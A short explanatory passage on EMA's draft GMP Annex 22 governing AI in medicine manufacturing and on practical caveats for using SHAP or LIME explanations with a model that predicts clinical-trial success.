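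Annex 22 was still a draft when Drapeau wrote in August 2026. EMA had scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July to gather expert advice on it. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reconsidering the draft's ban on generative AI in critical manufacturing. Because the annex covers how companies make medicines, it wouldn't apply to decisions about whether to run a trial or how to design it.

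A company that adopted the SHAP-or-LIME requirement for its trial-success model would still have to choose a method and its settings. SHAP and LIME can rank the same inputs differently, and SHAP values change with the background data. The company should therefore record these choices and test the method on a model with a planted signal before asking reviewers to rely on its explanations.
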